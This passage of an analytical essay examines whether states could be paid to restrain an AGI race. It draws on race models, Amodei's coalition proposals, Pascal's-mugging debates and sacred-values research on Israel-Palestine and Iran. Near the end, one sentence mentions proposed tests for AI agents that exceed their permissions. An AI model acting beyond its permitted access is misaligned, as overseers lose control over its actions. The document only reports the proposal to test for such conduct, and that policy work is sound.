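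Armstrong and his co-writers suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Promising the loser a share of the gains changes a team's payoffs in the same way. With two teams, linear utility and e = 1 at the start, if the winner must give the loser a fifth of the gains, the loser gets a quarter of what the winner keeps, so e falls to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 33%. If the winner must give up a third, the loser gets half of what the winner keeps, and the chance of disaster falls to zero. With γ = 2 and a prize of 1,000, a share of 0.1% would be enough to bring it to zero, if a loser without a share is still as badly off as after a disaster.

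Those results depend on ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams and μ = 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. This complicates any agreement on shares, because inspectors who check compliance will also reveal who is ahead. If every team knows all the capabilities, the one-third share that removed the danger now leaves it at 42%. To bring it below 10%, the winner would have to give up about 47%, which is almost an even split. An even split brings e to zero and removes the danger, whatever the teams know. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches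 a similar result about the incentive to deploy first.

The numbers come from a very simple model in which teams cannot choose to stop. A share of the gains makes them safer, which may slow them down, but that falls short of restraint. The model also leaves out enmity above 1, which would describe a team that prefers disaster to a rival's victory. A government that sees life under its rival as worse than catastrophe may have this preference, and a share of the rival's wealth may do little to change its mind.

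Adding teams raises the chance of disaster. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, the chance is 80% when enmity is at e = 1, and halving enmity only lowers it to 60%. A pool that includes only the two leading states would help less if several others were close behind.

### Amodei's carrot and stick

The best-known proposal by an AI executive to offer rivals the benefits of AI is the "entente strategy" that Dario Amodei of Anthropic recommended in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its own chip supply, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, which he called the stick. It would also offer what he called the carrot, distributing AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for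 their support for its strategy of promoting democracy.

He expected this to isolate the coalition's worst adversaries until they were better off accepting the same bargain as everyone else, in which they would "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits" and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

Amodei's plan would deny a rival chips, which lowers p, its chance of winning, so the rival should accept a smaller share of the gains. The plan also offers the rival benefits that grow with the technology, as a share does, although Amodei names no fraction. If the coalition could cut a rival's chance of winning to 5%, even a government with linear utility should accept a twentieth of the gains from a sure success. Access to new medicines and cheap AI could easily be worth that much to the country.

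Its rulers might see it differently. Amodei wants democracies to use superior AI to win the "information war" against autocracies, and he hopes uncensored AI will give dissidents powerful tools against repressive governments. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on his essay, describes benefits that persuade autocracies to stop competing, after which the same technology defeats their censorship and helps democratize them. A ruling party that expects to lose power by accepting the benefits will not value them as a gain in national wealth. It may consider the share worse than nothing, and a larger share would not help.

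In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the strategy as fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

By January 2026 Amodei sounded less hopeful about bargaining. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he wrote that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He did not see "how we could possibly convince them to stop", given the technology's economic and military value and the lack of any way to enforce a deal. Paying in a share of the gains answers his economic point, because the payment rises with the value of what the state gives up. It answers the military point only if the share includes some protection, and it does not help with enforcement.

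Amodei's next proposal, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), did include protection. He described a coalition whose members would share chips, spread AI's benefits among themselves and defend one another against adversaries' AI. The coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit less like-minded countries that were prepared to meet its standards "in exchange for the enormous benefits of membership". He hoped the whole world would eventually join.

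Amodei wrote that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. A government like China's would find it hard to reconcile that authority with those requirements. Countries outside the coalition would get no chips from it, and Amodei wanted the disadvantages of staying out to be clear. He compared a state facing a rival three years ahead in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. If Chinese leaders accept the comparison, they have a strong reason to want the protection of membership, but an equally strong reason not to depend on the United States for it.

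In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together, and wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also wanted to keep the restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). NDTV adds that he urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" and asked for a crackdown on chip smuggling and unauthorised distillation. Neither report mentions offering China a share of the gains, or any other payment, for slowing down.

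The state newspaper China Daily objected that the proposed coordination among American companies was like a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper did want China and the United States to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone. A share of the AGI gains, however large, would meet the same objection if China had no part in writing the terms.

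## The case for discounting extreme claims, as in Pascal's mugging

Unlike a share, a fixed payment forces both the buyer and the seller to decide how seriously to take a claim that AGI will bring almost unlimited wealth or power. Philosophers have worked on the same problem through a thought experiment, Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a vast payoff dictates the choice of anyone who maximizes expected value. (The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's argument that the chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes belief in God a good bet.)

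### The mugger and the adviser

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to kill 3^^^^3 people with "magic powers from outside the Matrix". The arrows stand for repeated powers, and the number has far more digits than the universe has atoms, yet it takes only six characters to write. Some formal methods of assigning probabilities give higher probabilities to claims that are shorter to state. Changing 10^10 victims to 10^100 adds one character and multiplies the victims by 10^90. Each extra character may make the threat a little less probable, but the number of victims rises so much faster that the expected deaths soon outweigh everything else. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that followed such a method strictly would pay. He would sooner have doubted his own grasp of rationality than paid, but he could not satisfactorily explain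 what was wrong with the reasoning.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the threat into a promise. Pascal carries 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 days, minus the one he gives up, so Pascal hands over his wallet. The mugger insists that his powers are finite, so the result doesn't depend on the strange mathematics of infinity.

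An adviser can use the mugger's method to argue that even a small chance of dominating the world outweighs any offer. If a buyer offers $1 trillion for restraint and the minister puts the chance of dominance at one in a million, the adviser can claim that dominance is worth more than $1 million trillion. The adviser can always win the argument by raising that figure whenever the minister lowers the chance. The same reasoning would justify spending the trillion on a perpetual motion machine if its inventor promised a large enough return.

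### Ignoring tiny chances

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argues that otherwise people will, in some situations, needlessly end up poor and close to death. The idea goes back at least to Nicolas Bernoulli, who devised the St Petersburg game. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, reasoning that a healthy man of 56 ignores his chance of dying within 24 hours, which was about that large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who ignore a risk may be wrong to do so.

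With Buffon's threshold, the minister could treat a one-in-a-million chance of dominance as zero and take the trillion dollars. But the rule fails when every outcome is unlikely. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) describes a game that picks a whole number at random between −1 and some large N and pays that many dollars. The game is clearly worth playing, but if N is large enough, every result falls below the threshold, so a player who follows the rule values the game at zero.

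Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, add that the rule's result depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. If a state has a 2% chance of lasting dominance and an analyst divides that chance among 300 equally likely ways to achieve it, each way has a 1 in 15,000 chance. Under Buffon's threshold, the state should then ignore all 300.

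Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by cutting off the best and worst ends of the range instead of individual outcomes. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and an N of one million, a player of Pruss's game would leave out only the 100 highest and 100 lowest results. The 300 routes to dominance would count together as a 2% chance. But the cut-off is abrupt. If an intelligence agency revised the chance of dominance from 1 in 9,900 to 1 in 10,100, a prize that had outweighed any payment would count for almost nothing.

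Small risks also add up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Yoaav Isaacs showed in 2016 that ignoring them can commit a person to taking any amount of risk for any reward, however small. He was criticizing the philosopher Nicholas Smith, who holds that people may ignore tiny probabilities but need not. Suppose a laboratory saves a little money each day by accepting a 1-in-20,000 risk of losing control of a system. Under Buffon's threshold it would ignore the risk every day, but over 20,000 days, or about 55 years, the chance of at least one loss of control is 63%. Smith lets the threshold vary between decisions, so the laboratory could consider the 55 years as a whole. He then needs another way to decide what counts as one decision.

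Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that someone who ignores small chances can also lose money through a series of trades that each look attractive at the time. For example, suppose a government counts every unit equally but ignores chances below 1 in 1,000. There is a 10% chance of a research breakthrough, which would give the government a 1-in-500 chance of a million units. The overall chance is 1 in 5,000, so the government treats it as worthless and pays 1 unit to swap it for a promise of 100 units if the breakthrough happens. If the breakthrough happens, the chance of a million units becomes 1 in 500, which is above the threshold and worth 2,000 units. The government then gives up the 100 units and pays 1 more to get that chance back, so it has what it started with, minus 2 units. If there is no breakthrough, it has lost 1 unit.

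Kosonen thinks this vulnerability undermines the case for ignoring small chances. It should also worry anyone buying restraint, because a government that ignores small chances might give up its chance of AGI for a small payment while AGI looks remote, then want to withdraw once the odds rise above its threshold.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives another reason for rounding down very small probabilities: evidence is rarely precise enough to assign very unlikely outcomes a definite probability. Nobody can tell whether a small state's chance of permanent dominance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, so it would be odd to base national policy on that guess multiplied by an enormous prize. But the same uncertainty means the chance could also be 1 in 500.

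### Setting a ceiling on value

If utility has a ceiling, as it does when γ is above 1, the mugger can't keep making his offer more valuable without limit. But the ceiling also has a drawback in ordinary gambles that involve no tiny probabilities. Suppose a government with γ = 2 has wealth of 1 and faces a coin toss. Under one policy, heads brings its wealth to 1,000 and tails leaves it at 1. Under the other, heads brings it to 1 million and tails leaves it at 0.999. The government will choose the first policy, giving up an even chance of being a thousand times richer than that policy could make it, to avoid an even chance of losing a thousandth of its current wealth.

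A ceiling on value may be reasonable for money, but Beckstead and Thomas think it is much less reasonable for lives. If the value of saving lives has a ceiling, the importance of helping a billion very poor people could depend on how many good lives already exist in distant galaxies, since those might have brought the total close to the ceiling. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) shows that if a planner judges outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare, a ceiling can lead the planner to choose prospects that are better for nobody and worse for some people. A government that wants AGI for its cures would find a ceiling harder to accept than one that wants it for national income.

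### Why every way of choosing has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas also show that the difficulty doesn't come from any particular rule. They imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the odds by only 0.1%, so refusing seems far too cautious. But after 50,000 trades the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so the holder will almost certainly die at once.

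Anyone who would take every trade therefore has to prefer an almost hopeless gamble to a sure year of life, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Someone who refuses one of the trades is timid, because at that point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in the odds. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

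Timidity also fails to protect people from long shots. A person who ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 accepts the devil's first 9,205 trades before stopping, with about a 1-in-10,000 chance of surviving. Similarly, an adviser could lead a minister through many small steps from a secure offer towards a gamble on world domination before the threshold made any difference.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, in a 2022 paper titled *In Defense of Fanaticism*. One of his arguments concerns events that a choice can't affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Suppose a planner cares about the total value in the world's history but doesn't know what it is. The planner can add 1 unit of value for sure or take a 1-in-1,000 chance of adding 20,000.

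Suppose the unknown total is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a chance of e^(−d/2,000) of lying more than d units from zero. The long shot then gives a 50.05% chance that the final total is above zero, compared with 50.025% for the sure unit, and a 0.44% chance that it is above 10,000, compared with 0.34%. The long shot also has a better chance of exceeding every other level, so any planner who prefers more value to less should take it.

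Now suppose the planner finds out exactly what happened in Egypt. If they would choose the sure unit whatever they learned, it makes no sense to take the long shot just because they haven't looked it up. If they would choose the sure unit after some discoveries and the long shot after others, then policy towards the future depends on research into the distant past. Wilkinson thinks accepting the long shot is less strange.

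A government can reply that it is responsible for its own citizens' future, not the total value of history. The argument also needs enough uncertainty. In this example, if the long shot's chance were below about 1 in 2,000, no prize would make it better at every level. Wilkinson can assume a wider spread for any given chance, but a real planner can't choose how uncertain it is. The philosopher Christian Tarsney draws nearly the opposite conclusion from this kind of comparison, according to *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, a 2025 forum post. He argues that background uncertainty can make it permissible to ignore sufficiently small chances of extreme payoffs.

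Maximizing expected value can end badly even over many gambles, though people often defend it on the ground that it almost always works out in the long run. In a story from Kosonen's thesis, Satan offers humanity a coin toss every fifty years, with paradise for heads and fifty years of agony for tails. The coin is so biased that it will almost certainly never land heads in the 20 million tosses before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Humanity accepts each toss because paradise would be so vast, and suffers for a billion years. A state racing for AGI may get only one chance, so it can't count on getting the average outcome either.

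### Trusting bigger claims less

The replies so far take the probability as given, but the minister may have been wrong to keep it fixed while the adviser raised the prize. Bostrom's Pascal starts out more sensibly, giving the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of repaying 100 livres but a much lower chance of repaying 20,000, since he doubts that the man has that much money. Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger never objects to Pascal lowering the probability. If a promise becomes at least ten times less credible whenever it becomes ten times larger, raising it can't increase its expected value.

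Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* traces the "leverage penalty" to a comment by the economist Robin Hanson on Yudkowsky's post. Hanson suggested a reason to expect claims to become less likely as their stakes grow. If the fate of a quadrillion people depends on one person's decision, at most one in a quadrillion people can be in that position. Before you look at any evidence, your probability of being that person should therefore be at most one in a quadrillion. Multiplying that probability by a quadrillion lives gives an expected value of at most one life, and a larger number in the mugger's story would not raise this limit.

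The penalty is much smaller for claims about states. At most one state can dominate all the others, and there are about 200, so someone who knew nothing else could give each state a chance of up to 1 in 200. Evidence about chips and laboratories would then raise the odds for the United States and China and lower them for nearly every other state. So although Hanson's reasoning gives Pascal good grounds to refuse the mugger, it is little help to the minister.

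Yudkowsky has criticized the penalty because it could make people dismiss claims they should take seriously. To overcome odds of 1 in a quadrillion, the evidence would have to be about a quadrillion times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* notes that even evidence that seems persuasive would leave such a claim very improbable.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a more flexible adjustment in a 2011 post, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He treats a claim as a noisy measurement and averages it with an estimate based on experience, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

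Suppose a planner's experience is that a major new technology typically doubles a country's wealth. Measured in powers of ten, that is a gain of about 0.3. The planner's prior, which is what they believe before hearing the claim, is a bell curve centred on 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The adviser then claims that AGI will bring a 1,000-fold gain, or 3.0 in powers of ten, and such claims have a standard error of 1, so they are often wrong by a factor of ten. Precision is 1 divided by the square of the spread, which gives 4 for the prior and 1 for the claim. The planner's new estimate is

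(4 × 0.3 + 1 × 3.0) / 5 = 0.84,

or about a 7-fold gain. A millionfold claim would raise the estimate only to 1.44, or about 28-fold. If larger claims are also less reliable, the estimate can even fall. When the standard error equals the claim itself, a 1,000-fold claim gives an estimate of 2.4-fold and a millionfold claim gives 2.2-fold.

Most of the discount comes from the shape of the prior. Under the bell curve, the chance of a gain of 1,000-fold or more was about 1 in 30 million before the adviser's claim. Under a Cauchy curve, which has the same centre and about the same width in the middle but much fatter tails, that chance is about 1 in 17. The adviser's 1,000-fold claim then gives an estimate of about 87-fold (a base-10 log of 1.94), so the claim shrinks by a factor of about 11 instead of 145. A millionfold claim gives an estimate of about 400,000-fold, so it shrinks by a factor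 of only about 2.5.

The table shows how this changes the payment, as a multiple of its wealth, wanted by a state with a one-in-five chance of winning. It uses the whole range of gains the planner thinks possible after hearing the 1,000-fold claim.

| | Linear | Logarithmic | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner accepts the claim exactly | 199.8 | 2.98 | 0.25 |
| Bell-curve prior | 2.2 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
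| Fat-tailed prior | about 530 | 1.44 | 0.22 |

With linear utility, a planner with a fat-tailed prior wants a larger payment than one who accepts the adviser's claim, because the extra gain if the claim is ten times too low far outweighs the loss if it is ten times too high. With γ = 2, the choice of prior barely matters. A government that values every dollar equally therefore has to know whether AGI resembles earlier technologies, which is what it and the adviser disagree about. The Cauchy curve is generous to extreme claims, since it gives even a trillionfold gain a chance of more than 1%. But a planner who uses the bell curve has in effect ruled out a 1,000-fold gain before hearing the adviser's case.

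### Where the adviser differs from a mugger

Pascal thinks the mugger's powers are almost impossible, but many forecasters no longer treat AGI as a remote possibility. The follower's chance of arriving first in the simple model of the race, 12% or 28% with a seven-month lag, is far above any threshold proposed for ignoring a risk.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek argues that the mugger's story has a fault besides its low probability. He compares the mugger with a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children and offers to release it, in exchange for Kaczmarek's pocket change, if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Both offers are very unlikely to be fulfilled, but he would accept only the warlord's. Snow in Los Angeles fits what he already believes about the weather, whereas believing in the mugger's magic would force him to discard his understanding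 of the world. Kaczmarek concludes that people may ignore outlandish possibilities, meaning those that could happen only if some theory they scarcely believe were true.

On this view, a planner can't dismiss a possibility just because it contradicts the theory that seems most likely. Kaczmarek imagines a device that would destroy the world under one theory of physics and do nothing under another. Someone who thinks the two theories are equally likely shouldn't switch it on. Similarly, a planner who gives a 30% chance to the theory that AI will rapidly improve itself can't call a decisive lead outlandish, even if the other 70% goes to theories under which such a lead is impossible.

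Pascal's mugger profits from the size of his claim, which is a good reason to distrust it. In a negotiation over restraint, the state claiming enormous gains from AGI will often have to pay for a race itself if the claim is false, but it still has an incentive to exaggerate, either to win funding at home or to get a better price from a buyer. A buyer who hears an inflated claim is in Pascal's position, but discounting the claim may not help if the state believes it. A buyer who correctly judges that AGI will bring only a 7-fold gain can't buy restraint at a price based on that estimate from a government that sincerely expects a 1,000-fold gain.

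The buyer can try to change the seller's mind, because both can examine the evidence. Pascal has no way to inspect the Seventh Dimension, where the mugger says his magic works. Governments can measure what AI systems do, how far behind the follower is and whether AI is speeding up growth or research. Each measurement reduces the error in the claim. If the adviser's standard error fell from 1 to 0.5 and the claim stayed at 1,000-fold, the planner with the bell curve would raise the estimate from 7-fold to about 45-fold. Discounting extreme claims is therefore a reasonable starting point, but not a reason to stay sceptical as evidence comes in.

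### Where the resemblance holds

The comparison is stronger for a lagging state that hopes for lasting dominance. In the simple model, a country 13 months behind has a 2% chance of arriving first if the standard deviation is six months. Suppose, using invented figures, that arriving first has a one-in-ten chance of giving it a decisive strategic advantage, that such an advantage has a one-in-ten chance of lasting, and that its rivals have an even chance of failing to sabotage the project. The four chances multiply to 1 in 10,000, which is Buffon's threshold. An adviser who says that dominance is still worth more than any offer has to make the prize enormous to offset those odds, as the mugger does. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) is closer to this case than Bostrom's version because neither relies on magic. Balfour's mugger asks for a pint of beer and relies on plausible facts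 about humanity's long-term future and a realistic but extremely small chance that buying the drink will affect it.

The minister should still check the multiplication. If AI improves itself quickly, a decisive advantage and a lasting one both become more likely, so multiplying separate guesses can understate the overall chance. If each of these two steps had even odds instead of one in ten, the total would be 1 in 400. Many planners would not ignore a chance that large, though they might accept a modest payment to give it up.

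Claims of unlimited growth most resemble the mugger's. An economy that grows at 30% a year becomes a million times larger in about 53 years. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and the Earth receives about 170,000 from the Sun. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would exceed all of that sunlight in about 35 years. Growth could continue in space, or come from activities that need little energy, but a few years of 30% growth would be weak evidence for either. A government can base its price on the growth that its evidence supports. It could use any growth beyond that only to choose between otherwise equal offers, as Beckstead and Thomas's revised rule does with extreme outcomes.

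## The case that sovereignty and security are not for sale

The arguments so far are based on the assumption that a government would sell restraint at some price, and differ on how high that price is. But people refuse to sell some things at all, and may take offence at an offer. If governments or their citizens see control over AI this way, offering more could make a deal less likely.

### Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

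The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied what happens when people have to price such things. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. A routine trade-off exchanges one ordinary good for another, as when someone pays a cleaner. A taboo trade-off exchanges something sacred for an ordinary good, as when someone sells a vote. A tragic trade-off forces a choice between two sacred values, as when a hospital has one liver for two dying children.

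Tetlock and his colleagues think that comparing some values with money is itself harmful. In their view, working out how much money a friendship is worth makes someone a worse friend, whatever the figure.

In one experiment, students from campus political groups judged five routine deals and nine taboo ones, such as buying body organs or paying someone else to serve a prison sentence. On an outrage scale built from seven-point ratings, the taboo deals averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68. The libertarians, who numbered only 12, hardly minded the taboo deals, so groups may disagree about what is sacred and what is an ordinary purchase.

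In another experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. Outrage averaged 1.51 when he quickly chose to save the boy and 3.43 when he did so after long thought, although the outcome was the same. The pattern reversed when he had to choose between two boys who needed the same liver. Outrage was then 4.37 if he decided quickly and 3.18 if he took his time.

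A leader who spends months haggling over the price of the country's AI programme might therefore anger the public even by eventually refusing to sell. The public might consider the same delay wise if the leader seemed to be weighing the country's independence against its citizens' lives.

The simplest economic model of a sacred value ranks outcomes by sovereignty first and uses money only to break ties. This ranking violates the continuity axiom that Arrow relied on, because a government that held it would refuse any sum that came with a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing sovereignty. Real governments accept larger risks than that when they host foreign troops or admit foreign inspectors. Under this ranking, a government would also have no reason to object to a larger payment, since more money could only help to break a tie, but researchers working on real conflicts have found people who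 do object.

### Peace offers to Israelis and Palestinians

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. Nearly everyone opposed the compromises they were asked about, but some rejected them however great the benefit to their people. The researchers called them moral absolutists. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists about giving up land. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes in Israel. About 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

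Each respondent read a hypothetical peace deal. A third of them, chosen at random, saw only the compromise. Another third saw the same compromise with a material benefit, usually money, and the rest saw it with a symbolic concession by the other side. The table gives an example deal for each group.

| | Compromise | Added money | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to the right of return |
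| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

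Adding a benefit to the deal made people who were not absolutists less angry and less supportive of violence against it, as an economist would expect. Among the absolutists, the same benefit increased both anger and support for violence. If the benefit had no effect on the settlers and students, differences this large would have appeared by chance less than 1% of the time.

The symbolic concessions made the absolutists less hostile. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust. The odds that a settler would strongly support violence fell by three-quarters. If half of the settlers would otherwise have strongly supported violence, that drop would leave a fifth doing so. Among the refugees, the concessions halved the odds that a person would feel joy at news of a suicide attack.

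These concessions had almost no practical value. The settlers' deal already said Israel would take in no refugees, so a Palestinian promise to give up the right of return would change nothing. The concessions also did not seem to make respondents more confident that the deal would work. Ginges and colleagues conclude that the absolutists cared whether the other side was also giving up something sacred.

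### Iran's nuclear programme

Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, tested both rewards and threats. They asked 1,418 Iranians online about nuclear energy and another 579 about nuclear weapons. 13% or 14% of each group said Iran should not stop its programme "no matter how great the benefits are".

In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes and hand their facilities to the United Nations. Some respondents saw the same deal with $40 billion for Iran, about $540 per Iranian, and others saw it with a threat of further sanctions if Iran refused. The reward and the threat had similar effects, so the researchers analysed them together.

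Among the 193 people who held nuclear energy sacred, adding a reward or a threat to the deal lowered their approval of it and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. The test results imply effects of about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small to moderate. Everyone else answered nearly the same way for every version of the deal, so the $40 billion did not raise their approval either.

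The researchers found no such reaction for nuclear weapons. They suggest that nuclear energy had more to do with sovereignty, since respondents were more likely to say that Iran needed nuclear energy than nuclear weapons in order to be treated with respect. Iran's leaders had also described nuclear energy as a right, while many religious leaders called the use of nuclear weapons forbidden. But the evidence that people reacted differently to energy and weapons is weak, because only 75 people held weapons sacred, too few to detect a small effect reliably, and a direct test of the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

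The sample doesn't show how many Iranians held these views, because it was 83% male and highly educated, and about two-fifths of the respondents lived abroad. Two of the results still matter for AI. Nuclear energy had become sacred to some Iranians within a few decades, with help from their government's rhetoric, so a value need not be old to be sacred. Money also made people angrier even though every version of the deal included a matching sacrifice by Israel.

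### How far the findings reach

Both studies used hypothetical deals, and Ginges, Atran and Medin worked on both. Much of the later work also comes from these researchers and their collaborators, including *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* by Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, which covers further studies with Palestinians. Broader polling in the same conflict has produced more mixed results.

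In July 2024, during the war in Gaza, the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research and Tel Aviv University polled 1,270 Palestinians and 900 Israelis on a detailed peace package. Their *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2024) found that 34% of Palestinians and 25% of Israeli Jews supported it. When the pollsters added incentives for one side only, four of the six for Palestinians each produced majority support, as did all six for Israeli Jews. Another test paired a benefit for each side. Palestinian support rose to 54% when Palestinian labourers would be allowed to work in Israel, a largely material benefit, in return for a concession to Israelis. Khalil Shikaki, who helped write up the poll, was also one of the researchers behind the 2007 study.

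Paired incentives had very little success among Palestinians in 2018, according to an earlier joint poll by the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research. The 2024 figures are consistent with the earlier findings, because support can rise among the public as a whole while absolutists become angrier.

Whether money helps a deal depends partly on how many absolutists there are. Suppose money raises everyone else's approval by one point. If 14% of people are absolutists, their approval would have to drop by about six points each for the average to fall. If 46% are absolutists, a drop of about 1.2 points each is enough, and if 80% are, a drop of a quarter of a point. The average can mislead, though, because a small group may have more influence or be more willing to use violence. Dehghani and colleagues found that Iranians who held the nuclear programme sacred felt closer to the regime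 than other Iranians did.

Tetlock himself doubts that most sacred values are absolute. He and his colleagues point out that a community's declared policy may differ from what its members choose. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone reframes it as routine or tragic. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) adds that most of the research involved low stakes, and that deference to sacred values must decline as the stakes rise, because nobody can commit unlimited resources to every cause. The stakes of an AGI agreement would be very high, so if this argument is right, what people say about their principles in a survey is a poor guide to what they would accept in a crisis.

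### Whether "never" is a bargaining position

A state that calls something priceless may just want a better price. Leaders who publicly promise never to give way also make it harder for themselves to back down, which can push the other side to concede first. A buyer who mistakes this tactic for a sacred value might stop negotiating too early.

The field experiments offer some evidence against this explanation. Survey respondents would gain nothing from a higher offer, and a haggler should prefer a deal with money to the same deal without it. Dehghani and colleagues also asked whether respondents thought the deal was meant to mislead Iranians, and allowing for this did not change the results. But respondents may treat a survey as a chance to send a political message, and they might reject money more strongly because they expect others to read the results.

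Political scientists have a related dispute about indivisible issues, which the parties cannot split. James Fearon argued in 1995 that states can usually divide an issue by paying compensation or linking it to another issue, and that when they cannot, domestic politics is often the reason. Stacie Goddard argued in 2006 that leaders can make territory indivisible through the claims they use to justify holding it.

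Two states can bargain even over a prize that can't be divided. Suppose each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize's value by fighting. War is then worth 0.4 of the prize to each state and a coin toss is worth 0.5, so both should prefer the toss. Robert Powell used this kind of reasoning in 2006 to argue that the real obstacle is enforcement, because the loser of the toss would still have reason to fight. If he is right, some refusals that sound like matters of principle come from distrust, and guarantees would do more than money or apologies to overcome them.

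Public opinion can still limit leaders who do not share it. In *Contested Ground*, Manekin, Grossman and Mitts (2018) used survey experiments to separate Israelis' material reasons for wanting to keep the West Bank from symbolic ones. They found symbolic attachment among many Jewish Israelis, including voters for centrist parties, and concluded that this attachment limits what leaders can agree to, no matter which parties govern.

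Some leaders talk like their absolutist citizens. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, told an interviewer in 2006 that Israel should apologise for the Palestinian tragedy of 1948 "and then we can talk" about negotiating the right of return. He treated the apology as a precondition for bargaining.

Other leaders have struck deals over supposedly sacred issues. In 2015, five years after the survey, Iran accepted strict limits on uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The agreement let it keep enriching at a low level, so its leaders could say they had kept the right while giving up much of the capability. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan 2013) argues that a strong norm can also give way in an official's mind when it conflicts with another, based on General George Marshall's thinking about chemical weapons as the US Army's chief of staff in the Second World War.

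### Whether AI has become a sacred value

The Chinese government comes closest to treating technological development as a sacred value. Xi told President Biden in Lima in November 2024 that China's right to development was one of four red lines that nobody should challenge. Yet at the same meeting he and Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so Xi still accepted a mutual limit on one very narrow use of AI.

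In October 2026 an opinion piece in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, used similar language about advanced technology. The writer, who directs a cyberspace governance institute at Fudan University, warned that China "will not relinquish its right to develop advanced technologies". The writer objected to one-sided limits that would lock in the American lead, but praised the reciprocal constraints of Cold War arms control and proposed that China and the United States agree on incident reporting and on tests for AI agents that exceed their permissions. The piece is not a government statement, but its writer evidently thinks a country can keep its right to develop AI and still accept limits on it.

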